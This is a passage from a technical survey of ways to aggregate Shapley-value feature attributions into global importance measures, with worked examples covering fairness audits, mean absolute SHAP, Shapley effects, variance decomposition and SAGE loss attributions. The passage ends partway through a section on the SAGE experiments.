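The two methods also agree for any model if the background contains only the two groups and the analyst uses interventional SHAP. Let D be a feature's attribution when A is explained against B, and let p be A's share of the background. By the scaling rule for classes, A's average is (1 − p)·D. Exchanging the two groups reverses the sign, so B's average is −p·D, and the difference between the averages is D. An analyst who compares men with women, with all of them in the background, can therefore use either method. The choice matters when comparing two of five ethnic groups, because the other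 three can influence the result.

For a question about only two groups, the direct comparison seems better, since it depends only on those groups. A shared background is better for comparing several groups, because the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C. Direct comparisons don't always add up this way. In the example, comparing A with (1,0) gives 0 and 1, and comparing (1,0) with B gives 0 and 0, but comparing A with B gives 1/2 and 1/2. Direct comparison may also be impossible with conditional SHAP. Nobody in B has x1 = 1, so B has no rows from which to estimate the output for such a person.

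#### Looking only at the protected attribute

Some audits skip the full division and look only at the legally protected attribute. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) propose testing demographic parity with that attribute's mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of its attributions ignoring sign. They treat a value well above zero as a violation and a negligible one as compliance. They trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and found a value of 0.05 for race, compared with 0.01 after shuffling race at random.

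The second half of that test doesn't work. Begley and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fairness value of sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The two models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people, because the retrained one relied more on marital status and relationship (a column with values such as "husband"). The retrained model would pass Jain and colleagues' test even though almost all of the disparity remained. The disparity is still visible in the full set of fairness values, which add up to 0.184.

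A small gap can also hide large contributions that offset each other. When Begley and colleagues corrected the census model with a method designed to remove the disparity, marital status and several other features still contributed to it, and the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset theirs. The corrected model apparently achieved parity by using sex to compensate. An auditor would surely want to know this, though whether it is acceptable depends on the law and on one's ethics.

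#### Equal means and equal treatment

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, argue that comparing attributions feature by feature can neither prove nor disprove demographic parity. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, coded 0 and 1, let f = x1 − x2, and put people with x1 = x2 in one group and everyone else in the other. Each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups. But the output is 0 in the first group and 1 or −1 in the second, so the predictions depend heavily on the group.

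In another of their examples, f = x1 + x2. In one group x1 averages 2 and x2 averages −2, and in the other group the averages are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds, yet the gap of zero splits into 4 for x1 and −4 for x2.

The objection is correct, but only against using the differences as a test of parity. The differences divide up the gap in means, which is zero in the coin-flip example. The split into 4 and −4 is also correct, since the model does reach the same scores in different ways. Mougan and colleagues would count this as unequal treatment. They propose a stricter test, which checks whether a second model can predict people's group from their complete rows of attributions.

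### The probability given to the true class

A signed average over everyone can also escape the zero result if the explained output depends on the label. The global Shapley values of Frye and colleagues escape it in this way, because they explain f_y(x), the probability given to each data point's true class y. In symbols, their sum rule from the previous section is

Σ Φᵢ = E[f_y(x)] − E[f_y(x′)]

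where x′ is a random data point drawn independently of y. Hence their reading of each Φᵢ as a share of the model's accuracy.

For two classes, these values are the class averages from above, rescaled. The probability of the negative class is one minus that of the positive class, so its attributions have the opposite sign. Let p be the share of positives, a a feature's average attribution among positives and b its average among negatives, both for the probability of the positive class. The global value is then p·a − (1 − p)·b. Since p·a + (1 − p)·b is zero, this equals 2p·a. In the census data, about 24% of people are high earners, so a feature that raises their predicted probability by 0.10 on average gets a global value of 0.048. The accuracy reading is convenient, but because 2p is the same for every feature, the global values add no information to the average over one class.

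The census results depend strongly on the version of Shapley values. With interventional SHAP, marital status gets clearly more credit than relationship, because the model depends on it more directly. With conditional SHAP the two get equal credit, because either one nearly reveals the other. Sex gets relatively little under both. Frye and colleagues then computed asymmetric values that add age, sex, native country and race before everything else, reasoning that these can influence a person's education or marriage but not the reverse. Sex then had the largest value, roughly 3% of the accuracy. This is a larger share than it seems, because all the features together add only about 20 points. If the mean prediction matches the share of high earners, accuracy without any features is about 64% (0.76² + 0.24²), and the model's ordinary accuracy is 85%.

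Analysts can also choose the order in which features are added to answer a specific question about discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. Adding department before gender gave gender a global value of zero. They then simulated a process in which men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and 64% of men and 36% of women got in. The gap in admission rates was similar, but the global value for gender was no longer zero.

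There is good evidence that global conditional SHAP values can be read as shares of a model's accuracy. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the global conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

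Interventional values can't always be read this way, because they can be negative for a useful feature. In the paper's example, a model predicts death from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Sicker patients get more treatment, so treatment is correlated with death, but at any given severity it slightly lowers the risk. Interventional SHAP combines feature values from different patients and gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as intense treatment for a mild case. As a result, treatment gets a negative global value, as if the model would be more accurate without it. A large negative value also appeared for a neural network that estimated the age of abalone from eight features, seven of them closely correlated measurements of size and weight. An analyst who wants shares of accuracy is therefore better off with conditional SHAP, or with a measure based on the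 loss, which a later section covers.

### Change over time

A bank that notices its average risk score rising can explain this month's applicants using last month's as the background. The averages of the interventional Shapley values then add up to the change in the mean score. If the model has no interactions, each feature's average is the change in the mean score that would result from moving only that feature to its new distribution.

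The averages can be hard to interpret when features interact. Suppose f = x1·x2, and last month the two features were independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, so the mean output was 1/4. This month each feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two are always equal, so the mean is 1/2. Each feature gets an average attribution of 1/8, half of the increase. Only the relation between the features has changed, not the distribution of either one, so someone who read "x1 contributed 0.125" in a monitoring report would look for a change in x1 that isn't there.

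*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) divides the change among conditional probabilities instead of features. A decision tree's mean prediction depends only on the proportion of cases that take each branch at each split. The method treats these proportions as the players of a game, switches them one at a time from their old values to their new ones, and computes Shapley values for the change in the mean. In the example, if the tree splits first on x1 and then on x2, the method would assign the whole increase of 1/4 to the rise, from 50% to 100%, in the share of cases with x1 = 1 that also have x2 = 1.

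They use conditional proportions because an analyst can change one without changing the others. The shares of all the separate subgroups, by contrast, must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others, and there is no obviously right way to decide which.

In one application, a decision tree predicted house prices $60,400 higher on average in high-income areas of California than in low-income ones. Two factors accounted for over half of the difference. High-income areas had more houses with over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom. (The paper suggests that the extra rooms may be for leisure.) An average attribution for "number of bedrooms" would have hidden that the second factor applies only to large houses.

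A forest of many trees has no single set of branches, so the method analyses each tree separately and picks the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For other models, it trains a substitute tree. Bewley and colleagues found that the unexplained part averaged under 6% for every type of model they tried, across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data.

A nearly complete explanation with only seven factors is impressive, but it may not be the only one. A tree that splits on x2 first would attribute the same increase of 1/4 to the share of x1 = 1 among cases with x2 = 1. Both descriptions are complete, and nothing in the data favours either, so the factors are best read as an exact description of what changed along one tree.

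### Features that mean the same thing in every instance

All of these designs assume that feature i means the same thing in every row. This is usually true of table columns, but if one branch records monthly income and another records annual income, the average for "income" mixes two features. It usually isn't true of pixels or word positions. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and the fifth word of a review may be "terrible" or "the". The average is still a Shapley value of the averaged game, because Shapley values are linear, but it measures the contribution of a position, which few people want to know.

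Marzouk and colleagues deal with sequences by fixing their length and averaging over all inputs of that length. This makes the average well defined, but it doesn't make the positions more meaningful. For example, Frye and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps, each recording an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity. The global Shapley values were spread over the whole second, since no moment in such a snapshot is systematically more informative than another. When they required earlier steps to come first, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The drop means that 25 steps are enough to recognize a seizure and later steps add little, not that seizures show themselves early in the recording.

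For images, looking at single explanations often makes more sense than averaging them. In the data-manifold paper, Frye and colleagues explain handwritten digits one at a time, and the conditional attributions clearly trace the pen strokes. Averaging the attributions over many digits would blur the strokes together. Averaging could still be reasonable if the images are aligned, as with brain scans fitted to a common template, because a position then refers to roughly the same anatomy in each scan.

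Otherwise the analyst needs units that recur across instances, such as words or topics in text, and objects or their parts in images. Bewley and colleagues likewise suggest that their method would need interpretable features, such as visual concepts, to work on non-tabular data. One way to compute a unit's global attribution is to add up the attributions of its tokens or pixels in each instance, then average the totals over instances.

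The average should count an instance as zero if the unit doesn't occur in it. Suppose "refund" appears in 10 of 100 complaints and contributes 0.5 to the score each time. Its average over all 100 complaints is 0.05, and averages computed this way add up to the mean prediction minus the mean base value. Averaging over only the 10 complaints that contain "refund" gives 0.5, which may be more interesting, but the denominators then differ between words, so the averages no longer add up to that difference.

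Adding up the attributions of a unit's parts can also give a different result from treating the unit as one player from the start. In the glove market, the two owners of right gloves get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. If they merge into one player, that player gets 1/2, because the owner of the left glove can no longer choose between them. An analyst who wants to know about whole words or objects should therefore hide and reveal each one as a whole when computing the Shapley values, if the software allows it.

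## Measuring size instead of direction

The signed average over a whole dataset is zero for every feature, so it can't rank them. The usual remedy is to remove the minus signs before averaging. For m instances, the mean absolute SHAP of feature i is

Iᵢ = (1/m) · ( |φᵢ(1)| + … + |φᵢ(m)| )

where φᵢ(k) is the feature's attribution in instance k. In the four-case example, x1's attributions are 4.25, 2.75, −4.25 and −2.75, which gives 3.5. The attributions of x2 give 1.5, so x1 ranks first, as it should.

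People who take absolute values generally want to know how much a model uses a feature, regardless of the direction of its effect. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) gives this reason. But a bar of 3.5 looks the same whether a feature raises predictions, lowers them or does both. LMU Munich's lecture slides *Global SHAP* give an example from a model of bike rentals. High humidity lowers the predicted number of rentals a lot and low humidity raises it only slightly, but humidity's bar doesn't show either effect.

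### How the bar chart became standard

Computing exact SHAP values for a whole dataset used to be impractical, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented an algorithm for tree models that avoids going through the subsets one by one. It explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM adopted it, and averaging over thousands of rows became fast.

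The same paper proposed the average size of a feature's SHAP values (mean absolute SHAP) as a measure of global importance, and argued that it was better than the measures tree libraries reported at the time. In one of its toy models, the predicted disease risk is 90 for people with both a fever and a cough, 10 for people with only a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Cough matters more, but two popular measures, the number of splits on a feature and the total reduction in error from those splits, rank fever first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, mean absolute SHAP is 25 for cough and 20 for fever.

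In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues put a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values next to a plot of every individual attribution, and warned that a single number does not separate how large an effect is from how common it is. The bar chart still became popular, and the SHAP package ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value. All ten developers whom Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (2021) used such rankings.

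The 2018 paper's main argument for SHAP values is consistency, which is another name for Young's monotonicity. This guarantee applies to signed attributions, and removing the signs can break it. Suppose that in one row a feature raises the expected output by 4 when it comes first and lowers it by 2 when it comes second, so its attribution is 1. If the model changes so that the feature lowers the output by 4 when it comes second, the attribution falls to 0 and the feature's bar gets shorter, even though the feature now moves the output more than before.

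### What the bars add up to

The bars in the four-case example add up to 5, but the output's average distance from the base value is only 3.5, which is the length of x1's bar alone. The extra 1.5 comes from cases in which the two features' attributions have opposite signs. In case (1,0), for instance, attributions of 2.75 and −2.25 almost cancel, leaving the output only 0.5 above the base value, but their sizes still add 5 to the total.

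The sum of the bars can therefore be much larger than any change in the output. For example, a linear model might add 100 times one thermometer's reading and subtract 100 times the reading of another thermometer beside it. Interventional SHAP then gives both thermometers enormous bars, although the output hardly changes. An analyst who wants one bar for both thermometers should add their attributions in each row before taking absolute values, because adding the finished bars would keep the exaggeration.

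Many charts nonetheless show the bars as percentages. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports mean absolute contributions this way for five datasets, mainly to compare the rankings that different methods produce. Rescaling is harmless for that purpose because it doesn't change the order. But in the four-case example, it would give x1 "70% of the importance", even though there is no quantity of which x1 has 70%.

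The bars aren't the Shapley values of the game averaged over all four cases either, since those are zero. Taking absolute values flips the signs of different cases for different features, so each bar is a Shapley value of a different game.

The bars also don't show the interaction. The model 8.5 + 7·x1 + 3·x2 has no interaction, and its bars are also 3.5 and 1.5. Each feature's half of the interaction is worth 0.75, which makes its attribution larger in two cases and smaller by the same amount in the other two.

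### Shares of the variance

An analyst who really wants percentages can divide up the variance of the output. Statisticians who study computer simulations had a way to do this before SHAP existed. Art Owen proposed it in 2014 for independent inputs, and Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, analysed it for dependent ones and named it the Shapley effect. The game is

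v(S) = Var( E[f(X) | X_S] )

which is the part of the output's variance that someone could predict from the features in S. It is zero with no features known and the whole variance with all of them known, so by the sum rule the Shapley effects add up to the variance. They are never negative, because knowing another feature can't reduce how much is predictable. *Regional Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with the game for a single prediction, whose values have no such order.

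In the four-case example, someone who knows x1 expects 17 or 10, and the variance of that expectation is 12.25. Someone who knows x2 expects 15 or 12, with a variance of 2.25. The full variance is 16.75, so x1 adds 12.25 if it comes first and 14.5 if it comes second, and its Shapley effect is the average, 13.375. Likewise, x2 adds 2.25 or 4.5, and its effect is 3.375. Both effects are positive and they sum to the full variance, so they can be read as shares of about 80% and 20%.

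Squaring the attributions does not give the same result. The mean squares are 12.81 for x1 and 2.81 for x2, and their sum, 15.63, is less than the variance.

#### Where the missing variance goes

The functional ANOVA decomposition explains the shortfall. It writes the output as a constant plus one component f_u for every set u of features. The component of a single feature is its main effect. The component of a larger set is what its features contribute jointly, after subtracting the constant and the components of all its smaller subsets. If the features are independent, the components are uncorrelated, so their variances σ_u² add up to the variance of the output.

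In this notation, the equal split of interactions described earlier gives each feature a SHAP value of

φᵢ(x) = Σ over sets u containing i of f_u(x) / |u|

Since the components are uncorrelated, squaring and averaging gives

mean square of φᵢ = Σ over sets u containing i of σ_u² / |u|²

The Shapley effect has a different denominator. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate Owen's 2014 theorem that for independent features

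Shapley effect of i = Σ over sets u containing i of σ_u² / |u|

An interaction among k features thus enters each feature's mean square with weight 1/k² and its Shapley effect with weight 1/k. The Shapley effect divides the interaction's variance into k parts. The mean square divides the interaction itself into k parts and then squares each one. For the four cases:

| Component | Variance | x1's mean square | x1's Shapley effect | x2's mean square | x2's Shapley effect |
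|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 (±3.5) | 12.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Main effect of x2 (±1.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Interaction (±1.5) | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| Total | 16.75 | 12.8125 | 13.375 | 2.8125 | 3.375 |

Half of the interaction's variance is missing from the mean squares, and for an interaction among ten features nine tenths would be missing.

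Mean SHAP sizes and Shapley effects can rank features differently. Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent coin flips coded −1 and 1, and let f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3. The attributions have size 4 for x1 and size 3 for each of the others, so x1 ranks first on both mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. The Shapley effects are 16 for x1 and 18 for each of the others, so x1 ranks last. The mean sizes correctly describe how much credit each feature gets in a typical row. But the interaction between x2 and x3 produces 36 of the 52 units of variance, and an analyst who looked only at mean sizes would probably underestimate how much those two features contribute to the variance.

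#### Shapley effects as a signed average

Shapley effects might seem to have little to do with averaging a table of SHAP values, but they are a signed average of conditional SHAP values with unusual weights. Weight each instance by its prediction minus the base value:

Shapley effect of i = mean of (f(x) − base value) · φᵢ(x)

Because Shapley values are linear, the right-hand side is the Shapley value of the sum of the single-instance games, taken with the same weights. The value of this summed game for S is the mean of (f(X) − base value) · E[f(X) | X_S]. By the law of iterated expectation, that mean is the variance of E[f(X) | X_S], which is the game that defines the Shapley effect.

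For x1 in the four-case example, the calculation is (6.5·4.25 + 0.5·2.75 + 3.5·4.25 + 3.5·2.75)/4 = 13.375. The last two products are positive because the attribution and the prediction's difference from the base value are both negative. A product is negative, and so reduces the feature's total, only where the feature pushes a prediction back towards the base value.

Every feature gets the same weights, so linearity applies here, unlike with absolute values. Anyone with a table of conditional SHAP values for the whole population can compute the Shapley effects by adding one column of predictions.

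### Why correlated features break the decomposition

The formulas with 1/k² and 1/k depend on independent features. The earlier model outputs x1. If x1 and x2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing x1 moves the expected output up or down by 1/2, so the main effect of x1 has variance 1/4. The main effect of x2 also has variance 1/4, even though the model does not use x2. The two main effects count the same information twice, so the decomposition includes an interaction that subtracts one of them, although the model itself has no interaction. This term also has variance 1/4. The three variances add up to 3/4, while the output's variance is only 1/4, because the components overlap.

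Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, in general, when features depend on each other, covariances between the components get mixed into the variance that each set appears to contribute. Other statisticians have redefined the components so that more of them are uncorrelated. Owen and Prieur object that the redefined version requires conditions that fail even for ordinary correlated normal variables, and whenever some combinations of values can't occur. It can also give a feature negative importance, which would rank a feature the model uses below one it never uses.

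Shapley effects avoid these problems because they are defined from the game alone. In the example with two equal features, each one gets half of the variance. Owen and Prieur also consider a model that returns x1 when x1 and x2 are normal variables with correlation ρ. The model doesn't use x2, but x2 still gets ρ²/2 of the variance, which is 32% for a correlation of 0.8. In a more extreme example, the model is 1,000,000·x1 + x2, and x1 is always a million times x2. The two features get equal shares, and Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because either one determines the output.

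As with conditional SHAP, a positive share doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Shapley effects also don't distinguish interaction from dependence, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out. Two identical features each get half the variance, and so do two independent coin flips, coded −1 and 1, in a model that multiplies them.

The weighted average from the previous section also applies to interventional SHAP values. The results still add up to the variance, by the sum rule, and a feature that the model never uses gets zero. But the results can be negative. For f = x1 + x2, the result for x1 is its variance plus its covariance with x2, a quantity that Owen and Prieur also discuss. It is negative if the two features are negatively correlated and x2 varies much more. In that case x1 mostly offsets x2, which a negative number describes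 fairly well, although a pie chart can't show negative values.

### Rare large effects and common small ones

Even without interactions or correlations, the choice between averaging absolute values and averaging squares can change how features rank. Suppose feature A has an attribution of 10 in 0.5% of cases, −10 in another 0.5%, and zero in the rest. Feature B has an attribution of 0.2 in half of the cases and −0.2 in the other half. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so B ranks first. The root mean square, which has the same units as the output, is 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so A ranks first.

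The root mean square is never smaller than the mean absolute value, and the two are equal only if all of a feature's attributions have the same size. A ratio of 10 between them, as for feature A, is a sign that a few instances account for most of the effect.

In *CIMLA*, Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023) use the root mean square to find changes in gene regulation in Alzheimer's disease. They train one model on brain cells from patients and another on cells from a control group. Each model predicts the activity of one gene from the activity of genes that might regulate it. For every patient cell, they subtract one model's SHAP values from the other's, then take the root mean square of these differences. Subtracting first matters because if a regulator raises the gene's activity in one group and lowers it equally in the other, its root mean square could be the same in both models, but the differences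 would be large.

They justify the root mean square using a linear model. A feature with coefficient w has attributions w·(x − mean). If the feature has a variance of 1, the root mean square of these attributions is |w|, the usual measure of importance for such a model. They assume independent features, but for interventional SHAP the result also holds for correlated ones.

In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP of a feature with coefficient w is |w| times the feature's average distance from its mean, which depends on the shape of its distribution. For features scaled to a variance of 1, it is about 0.80·|w| if the feature is normally distributed and about 0.20·|w| if it is a yes/no feature that is "yes" in 1% of cases. Two features with equal standardized coefficients can therefore differ by a factor of four in mean absolute SHAP. This is a good argument for using the root mean square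 if the aim is to generalize regression coefficients. Someone interested in what happens to a typical applicant may well prefer a measure that ranks the rare feature lower.

### Importance is not direction

Once readers know that a feature is important, they tend to assume that more of it means a higher or a lower prediction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that this doesn't follow. Their example is

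f = a·(x1² − E[x1²]) + c·x2

where x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x1 is symmetric around 0. The model has no interaction, so the SHAP values are the two terms themselves. Mean absolute SHAP is |a|·E|x1² − 1| for x1 and |c|·E|x2| for x2, and a large enough a puts x1 first.

In a straight-line fit to the model's output, the slope for x1 is E[x1·f]. This equals a·E[x1³], because the other terms are zero when x1 has mean 0 and is independent of x2. If x1 is also symmetric, E[x1³] is zero, so x1 has slope 0, while x2 has slope c. If both features are normal and a = c = 1, mean absolute SHAP is 0.97 for x1 and 0.80 for x2, but the slopes are 0 and 1. Body temperature would behave like x1 in a risk score that rises at both very low and very high temperatures.

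Some analysts report direction separately. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses mean absolute SHAP to measure size and the correlation between a feature's value and its attribution to measure direction. That correlation is also zero for x1 here, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the bar chart with a table. They take the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear regression to the model's output, with everything standardized. Each row lists a feature's SHAP importance next to its regression coefficient, with a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value. They also check the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's output that it reproduces, and its stability, which is how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

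In a random forest that predicts Californian house prices, median income ranks first on SHAP importance and has a clear positive coefficient of 0.78. Average occupancy ranks second, but its coefficient is −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, and the table lists its direction as "ambiguous". Conversely, in a model of buildings' heating needs, relative compactness ranks only fifth on SHAP importance but has the second-largest coefficient.

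They tested the table in four experiments:

- On simulated data where they knew each feature's role, the table got the sign of every truly directional feature right in 100 repetitions. It gave a clear direction to features without one about 7% of the time.
- With real features from seven datasets and invented outcomes, they checked whether the intervals contained the coefficients computed from the full sample. They did so at least 97% of the time on six datasets, but only 75% of the time on the Californian one.
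- With the original outcomes, every top feature had a clear direction in the models of airfoil noise and power-plant output. In the model of bike rentals, 36% had none.
- Resampling showed that fidelity and stability are different things. The regression reproduced 78% of the variance for the Californian model, but its coefficients were the least stable of all, with a score of 0.64 out of 1. For bike rentals it reproduced only 40%, with a stability of 0.89.

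The table is a clear improvement on a bare ranking, but the intervals don't account for the fact that the features were selected using the same data, and the tests cover only regression models. An "ambiguous" label also needs further analysis, because the effect might be U-shaped or might run in opposite directions in different regions, and a single coefficient can't distinguish these.

### Which statistic answers which question

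The four-case example gives a different pair of numbers for each of the usual questions:

| Question | Statistic | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the feature move a group's mean prediction, and how far? | Signed average over the group (here, the cases with x1 = 1) | 3.5 | 0 |
| How far does the feature move a prediction on average? | Mean absolute SHAP | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| How far does it move predictions if large effects count for more? | Root mean square SHAP | 3.58 | 1.68 |
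| What share of the output's variance does the feature get? | Shapley effect | 80% | 20% |
| Does the output tend to rise or fall with the feature? | Slope of a linear regression on the output | 7 | 3 |

Mean absolute SHAP is usually good enough for a quick ranking, provided nobody reads the bars as shares. Computing the root mean square from the same table takes little extra work, and if the two rankings disagree, the analyst should look at the individual attributions before reporting either. None of the five statistics uses the true outcomes, so a feature can score highly on all of them even if it makes the model's predictions worse.

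## Attributing the model's accuracy instead of its output

Taking absolute values keeps a feature's attributions from cancelling to zero when averaged over the whole dataset, but the result is no longer linear. The alternative is to keep the plain average and change the game to measure how accurate a prediction is rather than how high it is. A feature then gets credit for moving the prediction towards the truth, whether up or down.

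### From the loss on one instance to SAGE

A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome y, for example by squaring the difference. Write f_S(x) for the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ for the base value. The loss game for a single instance is

v(S) = ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(f_S(x), y)

This is how much knowing the features in S reduces the loss, compared with predicting the base value. It is negative if those features make the prediction worse. The Shapley values of this game divide the instance's total reduction in loss among the features.

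Averaging the game over all instances gives the expected reduction in loss:

v̄(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X), Y)]

Covert and colleagues call the Shapley values of this averaged game SAGE values, for Shapley additive global importance. By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is the plain mean of its loss attributions:

φᵢ(v̄) = mean over all instances of φᵢ(v)

SAGE values also satisfy the sum rule, so they add up to the loss from always predicting the base value minus the full model's loss.

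Unlike the signed average of SHAP values, this average doesn't vanish, because the loss compares each prediction with that instance's own outcome. Frye and colleagues define their global values in the same way, using one minus the probability of the true class as the loss.

If the model in the four-case example is perfect, the true outcomes are 20, 14, 10 and 10. In case (1,1), the squared loss is then (13.5 − 20)² = 42.25 with neither feature known, 9 with only x1 known, 25 with only x2 known, and 0 with both known. Adding x1 first reduces the loss by 33.25, and adding it second reduces it by 25. The loss attribution of x1 is the average, 29.125.

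| Case (x1, x2) | Loss, nothing known | Loss, only x1 known | Loss, only x2 known | Loss, both known | Loss attribution of x1 | Loss attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 42.25 | 9 | 25 | 0 | 29.125 | 13.125 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 9 | 4 | 0 | −2.375 | 2.625 |
| (0,1) | 12.25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 18.625 | −6.375 |
| (0,0) | 12.25 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8.125 | 4.125 |
| Mean | 16.75 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 13.375 | 3.375 |

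The mean losses in the last row give the same SAGE values directly.

Two attributions are negative even though the model makes no errors. In case (1,0), the base value of 13.5 happens to be close to the true value of 14, and learning that x1 is 1 moves the expectation further away, to 17. A negative loss attribution in one row therefore does not indicate a fault in the model.

### Why the SAGE values equal the variance shares here

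The SAGE values of 13.375 and 3.375 are also the Shapley effects from the previous section. If the model is perfect and the loss is squared error, the loss with nothing known is the variance of the output, and the loss with S known is the variance that remains. The difference is the variance that S predicts, which is the value of S in the game that defines Shapley effects.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses this version of SAGE, with the model's output as the target. The resulting values add up to the output's variance and can't be negative. Covert and colleagues show that the two measures are also equal for noisy outcomes if the model predicts the mean outcome for each combination of features, but they generally differ for other models.

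Only the averages agree, though. The previous section obtained the Shapley effects by multiplying each attribution by the prediction's distance from the base value. For x1 in case (1,1), this product is 27.625, while the loss attribution is 29.125. In case (1,0), even the signs differ, with a product of 1.375 and a loss attribution of −2.375. To see which instances a feature helps with, one needs the loss attributions.

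### When output and accuracy disagree

Suppose the true outcome is Y = x1, but the model is f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The model uses x2 even though it is unrelated to Y. Each SHAP value is 1 or −1, so mean absolute SHAP is 1 for both features, and a bar chart shows them as equally important.

The base value is 0, and the mean squared loss is 1 with nothing known, 0 with only x1 known, 2 with only x2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature x1 reduces the loss by 1 whether it comes first or second, and x2 increases it by 1 either way. The SAGE values are therefore +1 for x1 and −1 for x2. They sum to zero because the model is no more accurate than a constant prediction of 0.

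For linear models with independent features and squared loss, there is a general formula. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, derive that a feature X with coefficient β reduces the loss by

2β · Cov(Y, X) − β² · Var(X)

whichever other features are known. The first term is positive if the feature really moves with the outcome in the direction that the model assumes. The second is the variance that the feature adds to the predictions, which counts against it. For x1 the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, and for x2 it gives 0 − 1 = −1.

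The formula also shows that a negative value doesn't prove that a feature is useless. If Y = x1 and the model is f = 3·x1, the SAGE value of x1 is 6 − 9 = −3, although x1 determines the outcome completely. The value is negative because the model exaggerates the effect of x1. In a linear model, this happens whenever the coefficient is more than twice the ideal size.

Johnsen and colleagues insist on computing such values from data the model was not fitted on. This matters more for loss attributions than for ordinary SHAP values, because a model that has memorized noise in its training data has a low training loss, and the noise features would get credit for it.

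### Classifiers and mutual information

For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. An optimal classifier gives every class its true probability given the features. Covert and colleagues show that the averaged game of such a classifier is

v̄(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S) = I(Y; X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, which is how much the features in S reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Both are in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A feature's SAGE value is then the information it adds about the outcome, averaged over subsets with the usual Shapley weights, and it can't be negative.

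For example, an outcome might be 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. One flip alone gives no information about the outcome, but both together determine it, which gives one bit. Each flip adds nothing if it comes first and one bit if it comes second, so each has a SAGE value of half a bit.

This reading requires the conditional version of f_S, which Covert and colleagues use in their definition. But their algorithm draws unknown features independently of the known ones, as *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) also points out. This doesn't change the total, but it changes what the individual values mean. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero under independent draws, so race can have a SAGE value of zero in a model that relies on postcodes. Two identical features can also get different values.

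Drawing missing features independently can also make the value assigned to knowing a feature differ from the information it carries about the outcome. Suppose x1 is a fair coin flip, x2 and the outcome always equal x1, and the classifier outputs the average of x1 and x2, so it is always right. Knowing that x1 is 1 determines the outcome and should be worth one bit. But if x2 is drawn as an independent coin flip, the expected output is only 0.75, which is worth 0.58 bits.

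With correlated features, independent draws can produce negative values even for a perfect model. Let Y = f = x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0, x1 has variance 1, x2 has variance 9 and their covariance is −2. With neither feature known, the loss is the variance of Y, which is 6. With only x1 known, the prediction is x1 and the error is x2, so the loss rises to 9. With only x2 known, the loss is 1. Adding x1 first therefore raises the loss by 3, while adding it after x2 lowers the loss by 1, so its SAGE value, the average reduction, is −1. The conditional version gives 0.78. A negative SAGE value computed with independent draws is therefore good evidence of a problem only if the features are roughly independent.

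### The SAGE experiments

In 2020, Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets, using independent draws for all of them. The data covered a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, demand for shared bikes, German credit applicants, subtypes of breast cancer, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The number of features ranged from 12 for the bikes to 784 pixels for the digits.

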